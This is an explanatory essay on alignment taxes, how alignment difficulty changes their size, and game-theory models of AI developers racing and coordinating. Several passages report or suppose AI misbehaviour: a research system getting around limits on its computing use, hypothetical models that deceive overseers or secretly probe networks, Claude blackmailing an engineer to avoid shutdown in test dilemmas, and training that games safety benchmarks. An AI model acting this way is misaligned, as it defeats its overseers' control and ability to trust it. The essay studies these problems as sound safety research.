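# Whether alignment taxes grow with alignment difficulty and erode coordination among AI developers

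## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. An aligned system often takes more money, computing power or time to build than an unaligned one, or performs worse, and researchers call this disadvantage the alignment tax, or safety tax. The size of the tax for systems far more capable than today's will depend on alignment difficulty, which is how much effort and how advanced a method it takes to align them. Researchers disagree widely about how difficult that will be.

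A common worry about competition between AI developers starts from this uncertainty and runs in four steps:

1. The harder alignment is, the costlier the measures that safety requires, such as slower training, limits on capability or long pauses.
2. The costlier the measures, the more a developer gains by skipping them while its rivals comply.
3. The more a developer gains by skipping them, the harder it is to keep an agreement to take them.
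4. So developers respond worst in the world where a careful response matters most.

There are two main replies. One is that when developers can see the danger, restraint is in their own interest, since a developer that causes a catastrophe suffers from it too. The other is that a government mandate can impose the same burden on every developer, so it gives none of them an advantage.

### The alignment tax

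According to Wiktionary, the phrase *alignment tax* comes from a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019, and Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In the talk, which Effective Altruism Global published in 2020 as *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and having a competent one. The tax is the gap between them, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment."

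Alignment in this sense concerns what a system is trying to do. An aligned system can still make mistakes, and making it more competent is a separate job. Christiano shared the talk's main diagram in the post *AI alignment landscape* (2019). In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, stressed that the tax applies to the diagram's alignment branch and not to its competence branch. Shah expected that coping with AI's wider effects on society would also take extra work, but the diagram shows no tax there.

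An alignment tax can range from zero to prohibitive. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and costs no more, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a prohibitive tax, aligning a system destroys everything useful about it, so a developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system. Most people who use the term expect something in between, and Christiano saw two strategies for that case. One is to pay the tax, either by persuading companies and governments to accept it or by negotiating agreements under which they all do. The other is to reduce the tax, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align until they can compete or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. The four-step argument is about paying the tax, and it would have little force if the tax were reduced enough, however badly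 developers coordinated.

The term "tax" covers burdens that behave quite differently. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, separated three of them in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is the ability that a model loses through alignment. Leike measures it by how much more computing power the aligned model needs, each time someone uses it, to match the unaligned model. If it needs T percent more, the tax is T percent. For example, if the aligned model can match the unaligned one only by writing two answers to every question and keeping the better one (best-of-2 sampling), it needs twice the computing power, so the tax is 100%. Leike gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs best-of-4 sampling on 10% of its tasks, but a reader pointed out under *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* that this is a mistake. Four units of computing on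 10% of tasks and one unit on the other 90% average 1.3 units per task, so the tax is 30%.

A development tax is the effort and expense of doing the alignment work, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. Most of that cost would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

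A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to align a raw model well enough to release it. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time of the essay, OpenAI could do it in three because it could reuse data and code. These figures are now out of date, and Leike warned at the time against assuming the improvement would continue. He wrote that more capable models will at some point need new alignment methods, because people will struggle to judge the models' work on hard tasks.

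Which tax matters depends on where the system competes. Business customers can easily switch models, so Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in an open market. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which gained wider adoption, although Leike conceded that the products also differed in other ways. He concluded that companies cannot sustain significant taxes of this kind unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them, which is an early version of the mandate reply.

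A developer can afford a high alignment tax on the AI systems it uses for its own alignment research, provided the tax does not compound from one generation of models to the next. If the computing for that research would cost 1% of the new model's development budget without a tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%. Delay is the harder problem, because developers have to slow down or pause if alignment research falls behind capabilities. Leike called that "a very difficult coordination problem."

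The four-step argument therefore depends mostly on a tax in the form of extra time, which Yudkowsky had already tried to quantify. *Aligning adds time* compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every possible shortcut. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project typically needs at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the hasty project would take two years, the careful one would finish at least a year after it; if the hasty project would take ten, the gap would be at least two years.

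The support for this is mostly analogy. Yudkowsky writes that most of a rocket's cost goes into keeping it from exploding, and NASA has produced nearly bug-free software at a hundred times the usual cost per line. The argument also relies on the time a careful AI project would spend adding monitoring components, running longer tests, getting human approval for every major step, and working without shortcuts it has to refuse. It would be surprising if this caused no delay. But the analogies don't show whether the delay would be three months or three years, and an agreement that survives the shorter delay may not survive the longer one.

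A developer can absorb a delay without losing the race only if its initial lead is at least as long as the delay. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that less careful groups will race ahead by default because alignment adds significant development time. As a remedy, it proposes a highly safety-conscious group that can expect a lead of more than a year. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this race with ordinary research and development, where safety testing at worst wastes an investment, delays a product or hurts a reputation. In a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), the tax directly reduces a developer's speed. The paper cites the closure of safety teams at major AI labs as a sign that competitors are already minimizing the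 tax. The closures are suggestive evidence at most, since a company can have many reasons to disband a team.

The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, and human evaluators preferred even a small InstructGPT to a raw GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. Leike noted that the comparison left out content restrictions, which may add a tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the hope that the tax will be negative for advanced AI too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that the tax would become an "alignment subsidy" if building AI systems to comply with the law reduces their developers' legal liability.

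The four-step argument does not apply where the tax is negative, because a developer that skips alignment only makes its own product worse. The InstructGPT result is weak evidence about the measures in the argument, though, because customers notice whether a chatbot follows instructions and pay for it, but all they notice about a six-month pause to study a model's hidden goals is the delay.

### Two games

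The later steps of the argument, from a larger gain to a broken agreement, rest on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The theory identifies which outcomes would be stable once reached, but it does not predict which shop the friends will pick.

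Two AI developers, A and B, each choose either "safe" (taking a costly safety measure) or "fast" (skipping it). A developer defects if it chooses fast when the other chooses safe, or when both have agreed to choose safe. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and for most purposes only their ranking matters.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

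| | B safe | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is safe, A gets 3 by being safe and 4 by going fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being safe and 1 by going fast. So A goes fast either way, and so does B, which makes both going fast the only equilibrium. Each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by both being safe. A promise to be safe does not help by itself, because each developer gains by breaking it even if it is sure that the other will keep its promise.

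Change one payoff, the 4 that a developer gets for going fast against a safe rival, to a 2. The result is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt:

| | B safe | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better by going fast if its rival goes fast, but it now prefers to be safe if its rival is safe. There are two equilibria, one in which both developers are safe and one in which both go fast. Both developers prefer the safe one, but they can fail to reach it if each fears that the other will go fast.

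The payoffs determine how much the developers need to trust each other. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will be safe. Being safe earns A an average of 3q, and going fast earns 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so being safe is better when q is above one half. If mutual safety were worth 11 to each developer instead of 3, the threshold would drop to one in ten. Katzke and Futerman (2025) rely on this property in *The Manhattan Trap* when they argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. The wider the gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one, the less certain each side has to be that the other will be safe, so even quite imperfect inspections can support an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, being safe earns 3q and going fast earns 1 + 3q, so going fast is better whatever the value of q. Inspections there have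 to come with something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty.

The two games therefore differ only in whether a developer gains or loses by going fast when its rival is safe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the developer gains and a trust dilemma if it loses. Roussel and colleagues include the same comparison in their formal model of a race between two states. They express it as a threshold for how bad losing control of a superintelligence would have to be for a state to pause when its rival is also pausing.

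Both games also assume that the developers prefer mutual safety to a mutual race, a preference that depends on racing being dangerous. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 in a round if both choose the unsafe action and only 1 if both choose the safe one. A lone unsafe player gets 2.4 and leaves the safe player with 0.6. Game theorists would call a single round Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because both players race and both prefer that to mutual safety. But the game also includes a risk that builds up for each player over the whole race. Once the maximum risk passes about 13%, two players who are always safe can expect more in total than two who are always unsafe, even though the unsafe action still gives a player more in every round.

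Alignment difficulty lowers both numbers in the deciding comparison. It raises the alignment tax, which lowers the 3 in the tables, and a tax large enough to push that number below 1 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into Deadlock. It also makes going fast more dangerous, including for the developer that does it, which lowers the 4. The four-step argument accounts for the tax but leaves out the danger, and the reply from visible danger does roughly the reverse. Neither can be right in general without some account of which number falls faster as alignment gets harder. The sections that follow are all about how difficulty changes that comparison.

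## Whether harder alignment makes safety measures more expensive

The effort of solving a problem is different from the price of using the solution. A vaccine, for example, can take decades to develop and then cost a dollar a dose. So the first step of the argument, from difficulty to cost, is not true by definition, even though alignment difficulty is partly a matter of effort and effort costs money. A developer deciding whether to cut safety cares mostly about what it would pay from now on that a careless rival would not. If nobody has found a solution yet, the developer also has to consider how long it would wait for one.

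### Ten levels of difficulty

In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), Sammy Martin tried to spell out what different degrees of difficulty would require. He started from a thread by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which described a range of possible worlds, from one where alignment is very easy to one where it is impossible. Each level of Martin's scale gives the method that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation.

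| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the system an obviously bad goal |
| 2 | Training on people's ratings of the system's answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) |
| 3 | Adding ratings from an AI that imitates human judgment (constitutional AI) |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that they could not judge alone |
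| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have improved |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to find signs of deception |
| 7 | Contained experiments on potentially catastrophic systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory that researchers work out in advance, because experiments are useless or too dangerous |
| 9 | A new kind of AI that replaces deep learning |
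| 10 | Nothing |

Each method builds on the earlier ones, so a developer in a level 6 world also has to pay for the methods from levels 2 to 5. The order depends on which methods solve problems that others leave unsolved, and Martin warned that it may not match how hard the methods are to develop. For instance, interpretability could turn out easier to develop than scalable oversight. Martin also guessed that there were big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

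At levels 1 to 3, a developer would do most of the necessary work even if it cared nothing about safety. Human feedback teaches a model to follow instructions, which customers pay for. The added expense comes from taking care to choose sensible goals, test unusual cases and patch mistakes, much as makers of highly reliable software already do. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (Martin, 2024) gives the example of an AI system for automated research that tried to get around limits on its computing use because its objective covered only completing the research. The system did not try to hide what it was doing, and ordinary care in setting the objective would probably have prevented this behavior.

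From level 4 on, a system's good behavior is no longer good evidence that it is aligned. Martin imagines an assistant called Helper that is accurate whenever someone can check its answers. When a user asks whether a new policy will raise the budget deficit, which no human expert can work out, Helper gives the answer its overseers would like to hear. Catching this takes better-than-human oversight. A level 6 system has a long-term goal of its own and would answer the deficit question honestly, because a lie would eventually come out. Even perfect judgment of its behavior would not expose it, so the developer has to inspect the system's internals. A level 7 system defeats these inspections too, which leaves the developer running dangerous experiments on systems it can still contain.

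Customers gain little from most of this safety work. Better oversight may make a model more useful on hard tasks, but studying a hostile system in a sealed environment produces nothing to sell and uses staff and computing power that could have gone into the next model.

At level 8, experiments stop helping because the system's abilities jump so suddenly (a "sharp left turn," in the phrase of the alignment researcher Nate Soares) that methods which worked on weaker systems fail on it. Martin describes a fictional company that spends years removing deception from systems up to human level, then applies the same methods to its most advanced system, which learns to deceive more subtly. To avoid this, the developer needs a theory of how such systems learn before it builds one. It can hire more theorists, but nobody can say how many it needs or when they will finish, so most of the tax is delay.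 At level 9, the developer also has to abandon deep learning and the products that earn its revenue. At level 10, no amount of spending is enough to align the system, which is the prohibitive tax in Christiano's original range.

Safety measures therefore require roughly more of developers as alignment gets harder, and the kind of resource they require also changes. At the easy end of the scale developers need to take care, further up they need staff and computing power, and at the hard end they need more time before deployment. In Leike's terms, this is a shift from a development tax to a time-to-deployment tax.

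Martin's 2024 article makes the stronger claim that the costs of alignment research and of checking its results both rise exponentially at higher levels. This can't be literally right, because the scale only ranks the levels. The distance between them is arbitrary, and spacing them differently could turn an exponential curve into a straight line. The curve also isn't based on cost data. Martin's reasons are more convincing than the curve. Researchers cannot observe the worst failures until systems capable of them exist, so they have to develop remedies on toy models that may not resemble those systems. Checking gets harder for a similar reason. If alignment is easy, good scores on truthfulness tests and a high refusal rate for dangerous requests are enough, but if it is hard, even long, realistic simulations combined with interpretability might give false reassurance. The two costs compound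 because each advance takes more work and the developer is less able to tell whether it was an advance.

Martin also argues that alignment and capability work overlap less as alignment gets harder. If alignment is easy, training on human feedback makes a system both safer and more useful, so the developer gets safety with little extra effort. If it is hard, the same training still makes the system more useful but only teaches it to look aligned. The developer still profits from this training, while methods that actually make the system safe would earn it little. Nobody knows which case is true, so people disagree about what counts as alignment research. Martin sums up the resulting complaint as "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities."

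Difficulty may also raise the alignment tax by increasing what an aligned system has to do. In Martin's account, such a system must be able to reduce the danger from other people's AI, for example by greatly improving computer security. The harder alignment is, the more dangerous those other systems are likely to be, so the aligned system has to be more capable, which makes it harder to align. Stephen McAleese, another writer on alignment, suggested plotting the difficulty of these tasks separately from the difficulty of aligning a system to do any one of them. Martin preferred a single scale because people who think one is hard usually think the other is too, but this pattern in people's opinions doesn't show that the two difficulties are linked. Leike, for example, knew of no method that would work on systems of unlimited intelligence, but thought developers could manage with one good enough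 for a system that automates alignment research. If he is right, alignment could be very hard in general while the necessary part of it takes fairly few resources.

### How the tax changes with capability

Martin's scale gives one level for a whole technology, but a developer's tax also depends on how advanced the technology is. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes the tax as a function of capability. Each level of capability C requires some level of safety S to avert the danger. Both can be measured by the total investment needed to reach them, in dollars or in months of researchers' time. The safety tax at C is then the ratio S/C.

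Some problems are "once-and-done," meaning that S rises until someone finds the solution and then stays flat, so the tax shrinks as capability grows. Engineers made large buildings less likely to burn down by using fire-resistant materials, for example, and the same materials worked for even larger buildings. Suppose a solution costs $10 billion to find and almost nothing to apply. The tax is 100% when total spending on capability reaches $10 billion, 10% at $100 billion, and 1% at $1 trillion. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, every advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings, so S keeps rising. If each dollar spent on capability requires another 50 cents spent on safety, the tax stays at 50%. Most real problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, for example, but they still use a little capacity in every message.

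Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax to peak somewhere in the middle of a technology's development, when developers have to pay for safety research and for applying it at the same time. Before then, the technology is too weak to need much safety work, and once it matures, developers only have to routinely apply what people already know.

The height of that peak probably matters most for coordination. If safety never needs more than 0.1% of what goes into capability, a developer with a budget of $1 billion spends about $1 million on safety, and paying should be relatively easy. If safety needs 1,000 times as much as capability, the same budget leaves about $1 million for capability, and Cotton-Barratt thinks developers would need "very serious coordination" to keep paying. A sudden peak is harder to handle than a gradual one, especially after a jump in capability, because almost all new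 work may then have to go into safety for a while, which would amount to a pause. A short peak may be easier to accept than a long one. The long-run level also matters, since competition has time to erode safety spending that must continue permanently, though Cotton-Barratt guesses that it matters least of the four.

More investment in safety lowers risk by degrees, whereas the argument so far treats a system as either safe or unsafe. When engineers understand a problem well, a little extra spending may reduce a moderate risk to a tiny one. For AI, where nobody knows how hard the problem is, a 10% tax might make a system almost certainly safe or hardly any safer. This complicates the argument's first step, because difficulty determines how much safety a given amount of spending achieves, but developers still choose how much to spend. In a harder world, they might spend the same amount as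 in an easier one and be less safe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges Anthropic similarly in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He considers its remaining operational faults fixable if the problems are within the range of its approaches, but sees a grim outlook for everyone if they go well beyond that range.

AI also differs from fire-resistant buildings in that it can do both capability research and safety research. Suppose each unit of capability work needs r units of safety work. If AI makes a dollar of capability spending a times as productive and a dollar of safety spending b times as productive, the tax, measured as safety spending per dollar of capability spending, becomes r × a/b. With r at 20%, the tax rises to 40% if only capability spending becomes twice as productive. If safety spending also becomes four times as productive, the tax falls to 10%.

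Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. On this view, systems about as capable as people would struggle to overpower humanity, because they would have to build an independent base of power or work unnoticed inside a company that is looking for them. By the time AI is vastly superhuman, researchers (many of them AI systems) may have learned to build minds that are safe by construction. In the middle period, systems are already dangerous and automation is uneven, so a could far exceed b. Capability research may be easier to automate first because it has clearer measures of success. Researchers can measure whether a program runs faster, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a line of research will make future systems safer.

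Recent evidence suggests that a is already rising. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed the pace of Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Faster progress on well-specified tasks also does not establish b. Safety research could have sped up just as much, but less of it consists of well-specified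 tasks.

Automation could also flatten Martin's cost curve. A reader of the 2024 article pointed out that constitutional AI is more complex than plain human feedback but may not be much harder to use, because an AI does much of the rating. Martin agreed that the curve was unrealistic because it left out help from AI. But a developer that automates alignment research first has to align the system doing the research, so the savings depend on how difficult that is. The developer saves a great deal if a level 3 method is enough, but if the system needs level 7 methods, the developer faces most of the original cost before it gets any help.

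### What alignment has cost so far

The oldest figures come from InstructGPT. Leike's estimate of its development tax included people's time, so computing was only part of the total. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the extra training used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. The model at first did worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on.

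The same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the performance tax depended on model size. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests after the training, while the two largest did as well or better. If that had held in general, growth in model size would have removed the performance tax without anyone working on it.

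Safety training sometimes makes models less capable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that had already learned to reason step by step. The models became safer but worse at reasoning. The researchers used a simplified procedure that added safety training at the end, so a company that combined the two kinds of training more carefully might lose less reasoning ability.

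Engineering can also reduce a tax quickly. Anthropic uses additional models, called constitutional classifiers, to screen its models' conversations for dangerous material. The version it described in early 2025 added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that the next version added about 1%.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a better idea can reduce the training data a safety measure needs. The team wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged across three kinds of dilemma. The team first trained it on about 30 million tokens (words or parts of words) of similar dilemmas in which the AI resisted temptation, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the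 example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. The team then got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of a quite different kind, in which a user has the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

That reduces the data needed by a factor of 28. Claude also did much of the writing. It drafted the users' dilemmas and then rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The rewriting was essential, since the misbehavior rate was 19% without it. Token counts leave out the researchers' time, and Kutasov and colleagues stress that they relied heavily on trying many versions of their data. That search probably took the most resources, but another developer can read the result and skip most of the search.

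Calendar time is harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. The delay is a disadvantage, but a company can slow one kind of training while continuing others, so the time it loses to rivals may differ from the length of the slowdown.

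Most of these taxes are small, but they don't show how large the taxes would be if alignment were harder. Nearly all the methods belong to the first three levels of Martin's scale, and the figures don't show whether those methods are enough. The sample is also biased, because companies are less likely to adopt a method with a large tax, and the tax of a method that nobody adopts is seldom published.

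In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

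The review was relatively lightweight and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions during the company's review. If METR is right, systems built at the present alignment tax are safe largely because they are weak, and that protection disappears as capability grows. Kutasov and colleagues likewise write that models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, and that nobody knows whether their methods will keep working. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations, including that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

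A developer can even lower its measured alignment tax by using training that improves test scores without making the model safer in general. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on dilemmas like those in their test, the models scored better on the test, but separate audits found no matching improvement. A company that stopped there would have spent little and scored well, but its model would still misbehave elsewhere. Cotra sees the same problem across the industry. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell from a good benchmark score whether training has made the model safer or just better at the benchmark. The low taxes of 2022 to 2026 could therefore mean that alignment is easy, or that it is hard and developers have not yet done what safety requires.

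### When a hard problem has a cheap solution

Olah's original thread compared possible levels of alignment difficulty with the difficulty of other projects, from building a working steam engine to settling whether P equals NP, a famous open problem about which tasks computers can do efficiently. These projects also differ in how much it costs to reproduce the result. Every new steam engine needs its own metal and fuel, while a proof about P and NP would cost almost nothing to copy.

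The solution to a level 8 problem could be like the proof. Until someone found the theory, a safe developer would have to wait while others went ahead, so its alignment tax would be enormous. Once the theory was public, every developer might be able to use it with little effort, so difficulty would have made safety expensive only for a time. Governments or charities can fund the search without any agreement between rival developers, which makes it much easier to coordinate than a joint pause. This funding would not help if the theory were found only after dangerous systems had been built.

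There are also obstacles to sharing safety methods. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other companies will use their methods but warn that the details may depend on Anthropic's models and training systems. Developers are even less likely to share a safety method that also speeds up capability research. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions in the acceleration assessment as aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A developer would have the same motive to withhold an alignment method with a large commercial benefit, and might use it without publishing it.

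Whether the tax is negative also depends on what the aligned system competes with. InstructGPT easily beat raw GPT-3, but a careless rival would sell a model trained the same way to be helpful, without the training to refuse dangerous requests. Users often complain about refusals, so the aligned model could lose customers to this rival even if it beats the raw model.

Safe developers can still fall behind even if most alignment work improves their products. Suppose that a safe system needs ten measures, nine of which improve the product while the tenth takes a year and improves nothing. Every developer will take the nine for its own reasons, but a developer that also takes the tenth will finish a year late. Coordination therefore depends on how much alignment work doesn't benefit the developer, and Martin's argument about alignment and capability diverging implies that this amount grows as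 alignment gets harder.

A more promising way to separate difficulty from cost is to spend heavily only on dangerous actions, as Ozzie Gooen proposed in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (June 2026). Gooen points out that the usual objection to expensive safety measures, that a competitor without them can charge less, assumes a developer pays the tax on every action. If a fraction f of tasks needs treatment that costs m times the normal amount, and all tasks otherwise cost the same, the overall tax is f × (m − 1). Treating 1% of tasks at 20 times the normal cost adds 19% overall, while treating every task that way would add 1,900%. Gooen's own example is a hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions, which adds about 10%.

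The money could pay for extra checks while a model works, or for a separate, more thoroughly vetted model. Companies could also redesign their work so that the risky part is small, much as they let only a few trusted employees use the company bank account while everyone else submits a request. Developers already offer models at different prices and levels of effort, and a commenter on Gooen's post observed that they put more safeguards on their most capable models than on their small ones.

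The overall tax depends heavily on how accurately the developer sorts tasks. If 1% of tasks are risky but the developer's filter wrongly flags another 5%, 6% of tasks get the expensive treatment and the overall tax rises from 19% to 114%. If the filter misses risky tasks, the tax stays low but those tasks remain dangerous. Gooen accepts that the idea would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, but doubts that it will be, given decent efforts to contain it.

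That doubt is most reasonable in an easy or moderately hard world. One of Martin's examples of a level 6 system is Planner, which schedules work in a factory. It produces excellent schedules but secretly uses a little of its processing power to look for weaknesses in the factory's network. Scheduling is the sort of routine task that a developer would leave in the cheap 99%. If a system can choose where to misbehave, the developer has to guard every task where it could do so, so harder alignment raises f as well as m.

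AI developers also face a less favorable mix of tasks than their customers do. Gooen lists the development of frontier language models among the tasks that are critical to get right. An ordinary business might need the expensive treatment for 1% of its work, but if half of a developer's own research tasks needed it, at 20 times the cost, the tax on that research would be 950%. That research determines the developer's place in a race. Limiting the expensive treatment to critical tasks also only reduces costs that a developer pays task by task. If a developer has to wait for a theory before it can safely train its next system, the wait delays the whole project.

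## How a higher cost raises the gain from cutting safety

Harder alignment raises both the cost of safety measures and the danger of skipping them. The cleanest way to test the argument's second step is therefore to change only the cost and hold the danger fixed.

### When skipping a measure pays

Suppose two developers are level in a race, and one of them is deciding whether to skip a safety measure. Skipping it adds an amount w to the developer's chance of winning and an amount d to the chance of a disaster. Let V be how much more the developer values winning than coming second, and let L be what the developer itself would lose in a disaster. It gains by skipping the measure when

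w × V > d × L

A developer gains from cutting a safety measure only if the added chance of winning times the prize exceeds the added chance of disaster times the loss. If the measure also costs money, the saving counts toward the gain.

Suppose the prize is 100, the loss is 500, and skipping the measure adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The right side is then 10, however long the measure takes. For the left side, suppose a developer starts with even odds of winning, and each month of lead multiplies those odds by 1.16.

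| Length of the measure | Chance of winning if only this developer skips it | Gain from skipping | Expected loss from skipping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 54% | 4 | 10 | Take it |
| 3 months | 61% | 11 | 10 | Skip it |
| 6 months | 71% | 21 | 10 | Skip it |
| 12 months | 86% | 36 | 10 | Skip it |

The choice flips at a little under three months, although the measure prevents exactly as much harm in every row.

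With either the one-month or the twelve-month measure, a developer's better choice is the same whatever the rival does. Both developers would take the one-month measure without any agreement, but both would skip the twelve-month one. If the rival skips it, a careful developer has only a 14% chance of winning and can get back to 50% by skipping it too, which is again a gain of 36. The result is a prisoner's dilemma. When both skip the measure, their chances of winning are still even, but each faces the added risk of disaster from both projects, so the race is worth 30 to each of them instead of 50.

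The gain from skipping a safety measure levels off as the measure gets longer. A developer that starts level with its rival can add at most 50 percentage points to its chance of winning. With these numbers, skipping a 24-month measure adds 47 points, compared with 36 for a 12-month one. If skipping the measure raised the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points, the developer would adopt the measure however long it took. A longer delay can therefore change the decision only if the developer's own expected loss from the added risk is smaller than what it could gain by winning.

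### Racing to the Precipice

Real developers choose how much safety to adopt. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models this choice with several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

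The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In this model, the alignment tax depends on μ, the maximum capability a developer can have. Full safety always lowers a developer's score by one point. That is a small sacrifice if capabilities range from 0 to 10, because skill will usually decide the race, but a large one if they range from 0 to ½. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, so a low μ means a high tax. Changing μ doesn't change how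 dangerous a given safety level is, which isolates the effect of the tax.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times e. The price is an extra probability ε of disaster if the team wins. The gain and the price balance when

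safety level = μ / (e × n)

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. This is the basic condition again, applied to a small cut in safety instead of a whole measure. Two teams with the maximum enmity are fully safe when μ is 2, half safe when it is 1, and a quarter safe when it is ½. Below full safety, doubling the tax halves the safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1:

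| μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (high tax) | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 (low tax) | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A higher tax makes disaster more likely in every column. More information does too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety whenever the next team is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, but they seldom win unless their rivals are weak too. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if there is less enmity between the teams and the tax is high, but total ignorance is never more dangerous than either.

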